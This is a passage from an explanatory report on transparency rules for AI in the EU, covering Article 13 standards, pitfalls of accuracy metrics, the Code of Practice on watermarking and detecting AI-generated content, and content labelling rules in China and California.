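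Article 13 is written for the deployer. A firm that buys software to rank job applicants must receive the instructions, and must then follow them and monitor how the software performs. Article 13 does not require anyone to give applicants the instructions. Article 50 covers the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, as well as marks on AI-generated content.

### From the law to a European standard

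Article 13 does not specify how to express robustness, for example, so without further guidance each provider would have to decide for itself. A harmonised standard should settle such questions. Following one is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a provider does so, the burden shifts to the authorities to prove that its system does not comply.

A harmonised standard for the AI Act comes about in five steps:

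1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The request for the AI Act covers ten subjects, including logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment.
2. Experts in a joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, write a draft. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't take part in the drafting.
3. An annex to the draft maps its clauses to the provisions of the Act.
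4. National standards bodies and stakeholders comment on the draft in a public enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows.
5. The Commission reviews the published standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has the reference published in the Official Journal.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* explains that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard, while "should" marks only a recommendation. An assessor can therefore fail a provider for leaving a field out of the instructions only if the draft standard uses "shall" for that field.

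The draft standard for Article 13 is prEN 18229-2, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2: Transparency*. Part 1 covers logging and Part 3 human oversight. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité listed logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1, and accuracy and robustness in Part 2, so older literature uses the number 18229-2 for a standard on accuracy. The portal's July 2026 list of major projects no longer includes a general standard on accuracy and robustness, but does include a standard on evaluating computer vision systems.

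The three parts have advanced at different speeds. JTC 21 submitted the logging part for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The German enquiry on human oversight ran until 7 October 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The transparency part was still under development that month. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the scope of the transparency part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

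### Who checks the provider

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Most providers may do this themselves, as long as they keep extensive technical documentation to support the result (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). Certain systems need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to do this. JTC 21 is drafting a separate standard, prEN 18285, on how to conduct these assessments.

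For most systems, then, no outsider has to check the instructions before the deployer receives them. Market surveillance authorities can examine the system and its documents later. They will be able to fine a provider up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for larger companies, for breaking the high-risk rules.

While the standards are unfinished, an assessor needs some other list of things to check. Buscemi and colleagues offer eight for transparency:

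| Check | What the assessor does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Local interpretability | Verifies that the system explains individual outputs in a way people can understand, using a recognised technique | Technical test |
| Saliency maps | Checks whether a visualisation highlights the relevant parts of the input | Technical test |
| Model cards | Ensures that standard documentation is available and up to date | Process check |
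| Datasheets | Looks for accessible documents on where the datasets come from and what they contain | Process check |
| AI identity notices | Verifies that users learn they are dealing with AI | Process check |
| Disclaimers | Checks whether the provider discloses limitations and assumptions | Process check |
| Risk communication | Assesses whether the system communicates known risks and uncertainties | Process check |
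| Understandable language | Confirms that plain language explains the technical terms | Process check |

SHAP, which AI Verify uses, would count as a recognised technique for the first test. A saliency map shows which parts of an image most influenced the result. If the map for a skin cancer detector highlights the ruler next to a mole instead of the mole, the doctor has good reason to distrust the detector.

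The researchers are trying out their full mapping, which also covers the other requirements for high-risk systems, with the Swedish lorry maker Scania. Scania's system detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal computer networks and must explain to engineers why it flagged particular traffic. Because the explanations are for specialists, plain language for ordinary users matters less.

The list is a useful start, but it matches Article 13 imperfectly. The notice that users are dealing with AI belongs to Article 50. More seriously, none of the eight checks covers whether the instructions state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The mapping puts its technical test of performance evidence under technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. An assessor who used only the transparency list could therefore approve instructions that contain no accuracy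 figure. Buscemi and colleagues say that their mapping is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive.

### Why an accuracy figure can mislead

Even if the instructions contain an accuracy figure, the deployer may learn very little from it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate at detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could reach a similar score by never reporting it.

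Suppose that 100,000 people have a mole checked and 200 of them have melanoma. App A labels everyone healthy. It is right about 99,800 people, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but it misses all 200 melanomas. App B finds 180 of the melanomas and gives a false alarm to 4,990 of the healthy people. It is right about 180 + 94,810 = 94,990 people, so its accuracy is 95.0%, lower than App A's even though only App B finds any melanomas.

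In the news headline that the paper cites, the 99.8% refers only to "ruling out cancer", which is a narrower claim than overall accuracy. The narrower claim wouldn't help in this example, because App A is also right 99.8% of the time when it rules out cancer.

Other metrics separate the two apps better. Recall is the share of melanomas that an app finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two into one number. These metrics can still change with the mix of cases in the test. The last column of the table shows App B on a test set with 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 harmless moles. It again finds 90% of the melanomas and gives false alarms for 5% of the harmless moles.

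| Metric | App A, 100,000 people | App B, 100,000 people | App B, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | None (no alarms) | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| F1 score | None | 6.7% | 92.3% |

App B behaves the same way in both tests. A clinic that read only the balanced-set results would expect 18 of 19 alarms to be real, but when it screened the general population, only about one in 29 would be. The provider's figure would be true, but the clinic could not use it without knowing how common melanoma was in the test set.

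Measured recall also depends on which patients are in the test set. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 melanomas came from people with light skin and 50 from people with dark skin. App B found 874 of the first group and 26 of the second, which gives the overall recall of 90%. But recall was 92% for light skin and only 52% for dark skin. In a clinic where half the melanoma patients have dark skin, the app would find about 72% of cases. The 52% is itself uncertain, because with only 50 cases the true value could plausibly be between 38% and 66%.

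Providers can reduce such problems by making the test set resemble the people on whom deployers will use the system. This becomes difficult when the set must match the population in age, sex, skin colour and diagnosis at once, because a set with the right shares of women and dark-skinned people may still contain hardly any dark-skinned women.

Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If one missed melanoma counts as much as 100 false alarms, App B's errors add up to 20 × 100 + 4,990 = 6,990 points and App A's to 200 × 100 = 20,000, so App B is much better. If a missed melanoma counts as much as 20 false alarms, App B has 5,390 points and App A has 4,000, so App A is rated better even though it never finds cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that any such weighting is ethically controversial, because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency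 of a health service.

The last decision is how well the system must perform. An app that replaces a dermatologist should perform better than dermatologists do, while one that supports a family doctor could be useful at a lower level. A comparison with humans also has to specify which humans, since the threshold would differ between the average dermatologist and the best one.

The AI Act leaves these choices largely to the provider. According to the Commission's request to the standards bodies, "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system performs its intended task, not the share of correct answers. The provider must justify its metrics in the technical documentation and report the expected accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on whom the system is intended to be used. But neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe a metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue convincingly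 that no uniform metric or threshold could work for so many different uses. This makes it more important for the provider to fix the metric, the test population and the threshold before testing. Otherwise it can try several combinations and report the one with the best result in the instructions.

### Missed deadlines and new dates

The standards were supposed to be ready before the high-risk rules applied. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

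One reason is probably that the request came more than a year before the final Act, so the committee started work while the law could still change. The subject is also unusually hard to standardise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* points out that a test method normally has to give different laboratories the same result, but many AI models can give different answers to the same question. Evaluation methods are immature, providers often depend on other companies' data, and frequent updates can make a test result obsolete.

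In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work with an exceptional measure, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Delayed standards can skip the formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. The committee then deals with the comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so a standard could be published with flaws that reviewers had already pointed out.

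The EU then postponed the rules themselves through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending regulation that lists the delay in the standards among its reasons. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the requirements, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The Commission requested it because ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard to which Singapore matches AI Verify, has different goals and definitions from the Act. EN 18286 does not specify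 what a provider must write in its instructions for use.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards, which include the one on transparency, are being developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

In the meantime, many companies turn to free online tools that promise to check their compliance with the Act. One of these had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such tools, including COMPL-AI, and ran six invented cases, such as software that screens CVs, through the eight that use questionnaires. Many of the 48 resulting reports restated the law without specifying what the company should do next or who should do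 it. The researchers conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and can give companies a false sense of compliance.

### Can one standard cover every use?

Some of the delay may come from the impossible task of writing one standard for every use. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation could be deadly in medical diagnosis. Lund and Bevara (2025), in *Standards, frameworks, and legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) transparency*, therefore favour adaptable rules for each sector.

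IEEE 7001's drafters faced the same difficulty. They sometimes could not foresee why a group would want information, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it. They also disagreed about whether a raw log is enough or whether people need an explanation, which can introduce its own errors. More information can even do harm, since a full explanation of RoboTED's behaviour might reveal private facts about the child who owns it.

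*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* accepts that a general standard cannot set meaningful performance thresholds for all sectors, but argues that it can still specify fields, vocabulary and the evidence behind each claim. For remote biometric identification, for example, the logs should show which datasets the system used, what threshold it applied and who confirmed the match. A second layer of standards could add requirements for each sector. One for clinical software might set minimum rates for detecting a disease and for clearing healthy patients, at a stated frequency of the disease. Winfield and colleagues similarly envisaged that IEEE 7001 would be followed by standards for areas such as health care and driverless cars.

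The white paper also addresses the variation in models from one run to the next. Laboratories would repeat the test under controlled changes and report how much the measured property, such as recall, varied. They would not need to obtain identical outputs. One of the paper's two authors, Piercosma Bisconti, is involved in drafting the European transparency standard, according to StandICT.eu, so its defense of the project is unsurprising. But the argument is sound for documentation, because an assessor can check whether a field is present and whether a test report supports its contents without knowing what error rate a hospital should accept.

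The danger is that providers could meet the standard just by filling in the fields. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards to concentrate on procedure and leave the hard choices about accuracy to providers and, eventually, to enforcement authorities. A provider could then follow the transparency standard, be presumed to comply with Article 13, and still report a recall of 90% from a badly chosen test set. A good standard would at least require the provider to state who was in that set. The clinic could then see that only 50 of the 1,000 melanomas came from people with dark skin, and ask for a better test before buying the app.

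## Testing marks on AI-generated content in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. It applies whatever the system's level of risk, unlike Article 13, which covers what providers of high-risk systems tell their business customers. The providers' technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

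The European Commission's guidelines treat marking and detection as separate duties, so a provider that marks every image but offers no way to detect the marks does not comply. They also define "technically feasible" objectively. A provider need not use techniques that are still experimental, but it cannot use its own lack of resources as an excuse if a workable solution is on the market.

Software that only performs standard editing, such as removing red-eye from a photograph or correcting spelling, does not have to mark its output. The rule also does not cover source code or very short output, such as a caption. Software must mark the result if it summarises a text or changes a photograph's meaning by removing a person. Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to put visible labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. China and California have their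 own labelling laws.

### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* turns the four qualities into tests. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. According to the Commission, more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part in the process. The Commission also paid for technical background work, described in its *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026). The studies, one on text, one on audio, and one on images and video, assess how well existing and emerging techniques might work and where they fall short.

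The Code's first section is for providers, and a provider that signs the section must accept all of it. The word "will" is important to a tester because it marks measures that signatories must carry out, while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider has complied with the Act.

| Quality | What it means | How a signatory checks it |
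|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the detector to tell the system's output from other content | A user-based assessment, with no metric |
| Reliable | The detector is accurate on content that nobody has altered | Error rates on marked and other content |
| Robust | The detector stays accurate after ordinary processing and deliberate attacks | The same error rates on altered content |
| Interoperable | People can detect marks whichever provider made them | Standard metadata from the start, and a way of connecting watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 |

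### Two layers of marking

The drafters concluded that in most cases no single technique has all four qualities. Signatories must therefore put two marks on images, audio and video, and on text in files such as PDFs.

The first mark is signed metadata, a note attached to the file which records that AI generated or altered the content. A digital signature reveals whether anyone has tampered with the note. But a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata, and social media platforms often strip it automatically (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*).

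The second mark is a watermark, which is part of the pixels, sound or words, so it survives a screenshot more easily. Its weakness is that detection is usually probabilistic.

Text that someone copies into an email can't carry metadata, so for plain text the watermark is enough. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes one such mark. A language model repeatedly chooses the next word from several candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "grey" and "overcast" would fit equally well. Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Readers don't notice the watermark, but software that has the key can check how well the words match it.

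A simplified calculation shows why length matters. Suppose that every such choice has two equally good options and that the key selects one of them. Unmarked text matches the key in about half of its choices, while a marked passage with 100 choices matches in all 100. If an editor then replaces 30 of those words, about 85 choices still match: the 70 left alone and half of the 30 new ones. Fewer than one in a trillion unmarked passages of that length would reach 85 by chance. A marked passage with only 10 choices, three of them changed by the editor, will typically match in eight or nine, but about 5% of unmarked passages also reach eight, so the result proves little.

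The Code exempts very short text from watermarking but requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that 200 tokens is roughly 150 words, according to a Euractiv report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). She said that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers.

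A limit in tokens is easy to check, but it is an imperfect measure of how detectable a text is, because detection depends on how often the model had a real choice of next word. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica" and the watermark cannot affect it. A 300-token list of facts could therefore be harder to detect than a 150-token poem. Because watermarks may be less reliable in texts of about this length, the Code lets providers restrict access to the detector.

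Other content can carry a single layer of marking in two cases. A product such as a car's navigation system needs only metadata if its output can't leave the device. In future, a signatory may also use one technique alone if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well as the Code requires.

### Testing the four qualities

To assess effectiveness, a signatory has to check whether people can access the detector and understand its results. If a detector reports "No mark found", some users will conclude that a human made the content, although another company's model may have made it or someone may have removed the mark. A provider could show the message to 200 people and count how many draw the wrong conclusion. The Code mentions such panel studies only as an option and doesn't specify how many people must understand the result. AI Verify's suggestions for interviewing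 users don't specify this number either.

Reliability is easier to measure. The signatory runs the detector on its own marked output and on other content, which may include the output of other companies' systems. It must report how accuracy varies with the length, size, diversity and meaning of the content. As far as possible, the test material should be new to the detector, which may do better on examples its developers used to build it.

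The Code's glossary is less helpful, defining the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. Read literally, this covers false alarms but not missed marks, though the measure on reliability clearly concerns both. Combining the two into a single figure would also be a poor solution because, like overall accuracy for the skin cancer apps, it would not show which kind of error a detector makes. A detector that misses 40 marks could have the same combined error rate as one that wrongly flags 40 genuine photographs, but only the second would cause trouble for honest photographers.

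For robustness, the signatory measures the same error rates after somebody has altered the content. The Code lists three kinds of ordinary processing:

- changes that leave everything in its place, such as compression, added noise or a new file format;
- changes that move or resize things, such as cropping or rotating an image, stretching a recording in time or paraphrasing a text;
- a trip outside the computer, such as printing and scanning a picture or recording music from a loudspeaker.

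Signatories should report these results separately. If a detector finds 99% of marks in original images, 97% after compression and 60% after printing and scanning, the average of about 85% describes none of the three situations. Results also depend on the strength of each alteration. Cropping out 5% of a picture is a much easier test than cropping out 80%, and the Code does not specify how much to crop.

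The signatory must also test against deliberate attempts to remove, copy or alter marks, and it chooses which threats are plausible for its type of content. For example, someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph by adding a mark that falsely identifies it as AI-generated. A detector that finds every mark but can't detect tampering wouldn't protect the photographer.

Interoperability concerns a more practical difficulty. Someone who receives a suspicious picture usually doesn't know which company's system made it, and trying every company's detector would take all afternoon. Open standards already exist for metadata, and signatories have to adopt them. For watermarks, each signatory has until 2 February 2027 to implement at least one of these solutions:

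- a standard way for other software to send content to the right detectors and interpret their answers;
- a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a detector shared by a group of signatories, which any other signatory can join;
- another solution that works comparably well.

Unlike the others, this quality has a fixed date and a list of acceptable ways to meet it. An authority could easily check whether a signpost exists, but that would not show whether it works across companies. A company that uses signposts and one that has joined a shared detector could both comply even if their tools remain poorly connected. Under the Code, signatories are expected to move to common standards as these emerge.

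### Testing without a pass mark

Under the Code's Measure 4.2, signatories test their marking and detection before they release a system and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real use. They may bring in independent experts. A company that builds an app on another firm's model can rely on that firm's tests, but the company building the app remains responsible for complying with the Act.

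Signatories are eventually supposed to use recognised benchmarks, particularly ones endorsed by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much of the Act. Until such benchmarks exist, they use their own benchmarks and industry best practice. The Code requires "a high level of reliability" but sets no minimum share of marks that a detector must find, no maximum false positive rate and no limit on how much accuracy may fall after compression.

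There are good reasons for the Code not to set numerical thresholds. A large image has far more room for a watermark than a 210-token answer, so a threshold that is fair for text might be trivially easy to meet for images. A detection rate also means little without a fixed test, since finding 95% of marks after light compression may be a worse result than finding 80% after heavy compression. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but marking techniques change so quickly that a threshold set in 2026 could be out of date before the first review.

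One objection is that each provider chooses the images, the strength of the compression and the attacks for its own test, and then decides whether the result is good enough. Two providers could both report that they detect 98% of marks after running tests of very different difficulty. Providers also have a reason to be lenient because, as Rijsbosch and colleagues note, they often want to offer customers content that shows no sign of being AI-generated.

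The objection is stronger here than for the accuracy of high-risk AI, which has too many different uses for one metric. Detectors for marked images all have the same task, so testing them on the same images, altered in the same ways, would make their results comparable even if nobody set a threshold. The Code encourages, but does not require, signatories to help build public benchmarks and reference datasets.

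The lack of a benchmark also weakens the rule on alternative techniques. A provider that wants to replace the two layers with a single one must show that the single layer performs at least as well as the Code requires, which is hard to judge without a numerical threshold. For now, the provider can rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities may review.

### How many flags would be wrong?

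A threshold would matter most for the false positive rate, the share of unmarked content that a detector wrongly reports as marked. Suppose a platform checks a million items, 5% of which carry a mark, and the detector finds 95% of the marks. It correctly flags 47,500 of the 50,000 marked items. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,500 of the 950,000 unmarked items, so about one flag in six is wrong. The table compares this result with those for a lower false positive rate and for a platform where only 0.5% of the items are marked.

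| Marked items in a million | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1% | 47,500 | 9,500 | About one in six |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 47,500 | 95 | About one in 500 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 9,950 | About two in three |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 4,750 | About 100 | About one in 49 |

The lower two rows are probably closer to the conditions in which a single provider's watermark detector would operate. It detects only that provider's marks, and even a popular image generator produces a small share of what people post online.

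Interoperability makes false positives even more important. If a shared tool sends an unmarked photograph to 20 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one flags it is about 18%, assuming their errors are independent. If each detector's rate is 0.01%, the chance is about 0.2%. These calculations apply to watermarks but not to digital signatures, because a valid signature practically never appears by accident.

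Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01% takes a large test. Suppose a provider runs its detector on 3,000 unmarked items and gets no false alarms. If the true rate were 0.1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the test shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. To support a claim of 0.01%, the provider would need about 30,000 unmarked items without a false alarm for each type of content the claim covers, such as short texts or drawings.

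That should be affordable, at least for large companies. Old photographs and books make good test material because they predate AI watermarks. Testing for missed marks needs fewer items. If a detector finds 950 of 1,000 marks, its true detection rate is probably between about 93.5% and 96.5%.

A correct detection result can still mislead readers. Anthropic's watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved in a text at some point. If a journalist writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries a watermark because Claude chose every word. The Commission's guidelines list translation among the minor alterations that providers don't have to mark. An editor who saw the detector's correct result could wrongly conclude that the journalist hadn't written the article. A lower error rate wouldn't prevent this mistake, so the wording of the result matters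 as much as its accuracy.

### Who can use the detectors

Signatories must let people check their marks free of charge. The detector must be open to the general public if they may come across the system's output. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if their detector is expensive to run. Authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations always get free access with no volume limit.

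The main exception is plain text, whose watermarks are less reliable. Until better techniques become available, a signatory may restrict the detector for text to verified experts from these same groups. This protects people from amateurs who treat an uncertain result as proof. But a university can qualify for access while a student it accuses of using AI may have no way to repeat the check.

Anthropic follows this division. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, anyone can use a free tool to check files for signed metadata. Text detection is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, and for some businesses that need it to comply with the Act. Neither this page nor the company's explanation of the watermark gives an error rate.

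However, according to the page, the output of six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark under some non-default settings. A tester who used only the default settings would miss this weakness and could record a good result for a model that developers run differently in their own products. Diep's experiments with personas revealed a similar problem in tests of chatbots.

Article 50(5) of the Act requires providers to give people the information clearly, at the latest when they are first exposed to the content. Under the Commission's guidelines, for machine-readable marks this means the moment when a person opens the detector to check the content. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that providers are meeting this requirement only formally, because most people can't access the detectors. This is largely true for text. For images, the Code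 gives the public a right to a detector, but people will use it only if they already suspect something. Platforms could solve this by checking marks automatically and showing the result, which the Commission encourages but Article 50(2) does not require of them.

Market surveillance authorities have more access than the public does. If they give reasons for a request, a signatory must provide its compliance documents and let them use its marking and detection solutions. The documents need only describe "at a high-level" how the signatory has implemented the Code. Signatories must also report how well their solutions performed in tests, but Measure 4.2 doesn't specify who receives the report, and the Code doesn't require them to publish it.

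### A test of 50 image generators

Before the rules applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined how many popular image generators marked their output. They chose 50 systems from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They obtained at least two images from each system, using one prompt for "A PhD student" and another for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. When a system refused the Trump prompt, they asked for a picture of a flood in Maastricht instead.

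The researchers then looked for marks in the images with a metadata reader, two watermark detectors and a verification tool for C2PA, an open industry standard for recording where a file came from. They also read the providers' documentation and any available code. A system counted as marked if they detected a mark or its provider documented one, so the study combined a technical test with a process check.

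| Kind of system | Systems | With a machine-readable mark | With a visible label on the deepfake by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own model in its own app | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| An app that uses another company's model | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| A model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| An app that does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 4 (8%) |

The 19 systems include five that marked only some of their images, so 14 systems, or 28%, marked images consistently. The figure for visible labels also depends on which systems are counted. Four systems labelled the deepfake by default, and another five did so only in the free version or if the user chose it, for a total of nine, or 18%. All nine labelled every image, not just deepfakes, presumably because that is easier than working out which images are deceptive.

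Metadata was the most common mark. Twelve of the 50 systems used it, and six of these had no other protection. Eight systems used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini combined a watermark with metadata, so at most one system appeared to have the two layers that the Code now requires.

Many of the smaller apps in the study relied on models from a few developers, chiefly Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both developers had watermarking tools, but the marks were often missing from these apps' output. If developers built the watermark into the model, the output of every app based on it could carry the mark. The Code encourages this, although the legal duty remains with the provider of the finished system.

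The results don't measure compliance, because Article 50(2) did not yet apply. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that companies had not disclosed, and they sometimes had to save images in a way that could have removed metadata. The main limitation is that they recorded only whether a mark was present, not how often the detectors were wrong or whether the marks survived cropping. Signatories to the Code have to give independent researchers free access to their detectors, so a similar team could now test all of them on the same images, altered in the same ways. This would produce comparable results, which the Code does not yet require.

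### Signatories, deadlines and fines

The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so the next day, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Signatories can therefore rely on the Code in every EU country. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July. In *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), it said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. By early November, it had posted the guidelines in 23 languages.

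About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The European Commission's list had 266 on 18 November, and 103 of those had signed the section on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona.

Several important providers of generative AI are missing from the list, including Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI and xAI. Of the ten companies with their own models that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, only Google and OpenAI are on it. A provider that is missing from the list isn't necessarily breaking the law. Adobe and Runway, for example, already used C2PA metadata when the researchers tested them.

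Companies that don't sign the Code may still have to compare their measures with those in it, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A provider that uses only metadata, for instance, would have to explain why it doesn't need a watermark.

Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, under a transition period added by the Digital Omnibus on AI. They don't have to mark content that their systems produced before August.

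National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule in most cases. The AI Office is responsible when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The maximum fine, as under the high-risk rules, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Authorities may reduce a fine if the company has followed the Code.

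For signatories, the authorities will focus on whether the company has done what the Code requires. This is easy to judge if a watermark or detector is missing. If the watermark exists but fails too often, the authority can use its access to the detector to run a test. It would then have to argue, without a numerical threshold to cite, that the result falls short of a high level of reliability or of the state of the art.

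## Content labelling laws in China and California

Unlike the European Code of Practice, China's labelling rules set numerical thresholds that inspectors can check. For example, the height of the label text on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the European approach because it describes the qualities a mark should have, but it doesn't require anyone to test for them.

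### China's fixed labels

China's first labelling rule, in force from January 2020, required publishers of inauthentic audio or video made with deep learning to label it prominently, but didn't define "prominently". Rules in force since January 2023 added the distinction between visible and hidden labels. The current Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which supplies the details. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis of the regime's first ten months, calls GB 45438-2025 the country's first mandatory standard on AI.

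The Measures, available in English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require a hidden label in the metadata of every generated file. They require a visible label only for services whose output could confuse or mislead the public. OCPL points out that the rules don't clearly define confusion, but the standard lists many typical cases, including chatbots, voice imitation, face swapping, image generators and music generators.

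The table shows the main requirements for visible labels, based on the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

| Content | Wording | Position | Size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "AI" or "artificial intelligence", plus "generated" or "synthesised"; a superscript "AI" is also enough | Beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle | No figure |
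| Image | The same words | Edge or corner | Text at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | The same words, spoken, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle | Normal speaking speed |
| Video | The same words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | Text at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least two seconds |
| Chat window or other interface | The same words | Near the content, or elsewhere on the screen, such as the top or bottom | On screen continuously |

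Users may ask for a version without the visible label. The provider can agree if its service agreement explains that the user is then responsible for labelling. The provider must keep logs for at least six months, and the hidden label must stay in the file.

### One image from generator to platform

An image generator that makes a picture 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 pixels high for a user in China must print words such as "AI generated" at the edge or in a corner, in text at least 54 pixels high. It must also write a field called "AIGC" into the file's metadata. A separate guide explains how to add this field to common image formats, including JPEG, PNG and WebP, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025).

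The field has seven entries. The generator fills in the first version, and the platform where the woman publishes the picture updates it.

| Entry | After generation | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1, meaning that the content is AI-generated | 1 |
| ContentProducer | The generator's name or code | Unchanged |
| ProduceID | The generator's number for this picture | Unchanged |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data, such as a digital signature | Unchanged |
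| ContentPropagator | The generator's name or code again | The platform's name or code |
| PropagateID | The generator's number again | The platform's number for this picture |
| ReservedCode2 | Reserved for the platform | Optional security data from the platform |

The platform must check the metadata of what people upload and add a notice for viewers. What the notice says depends on the state in which the picture arrives:

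- If the woman uploads the original file, the platform finds the hidden label and tells viewers that the picture is AI-generated.
- If she uploads a screenshot, the hidden label is gone. If she declares that she used AI, the platform tells viewers that the picture may be AI-generated and sets the Label entry to 2.
- If she uploads a screenshot and declares nothing, but the platform notices the words in the corner or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the picture is AI-generated. The Label entry is then 3.
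- If she also crops out the words and the platform notices nothing, viewers see no notice at all.

In the third case, the platform reports only a suspicion that AI generated the picture, even though the picture carries a visible statement that it did. This is sensible, since anyone can type those words onto a genuine photograph.

If another platform later republishes the picture, that platform's name replaces the first platform's name. An investigator could then use the metadata to identify the generator and the latest platform, but not any platforms in between.

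### What an inspector can and can't measure

An inspector can check the generator in a few minutes by making a picture, measuring the text and reading the metadata. Two inspectors would rarely disagree, except perhaps over whether the font is "clear and distinguishable". The minimum height is a percentage, so it works equally well for a thumbnail and a poster.

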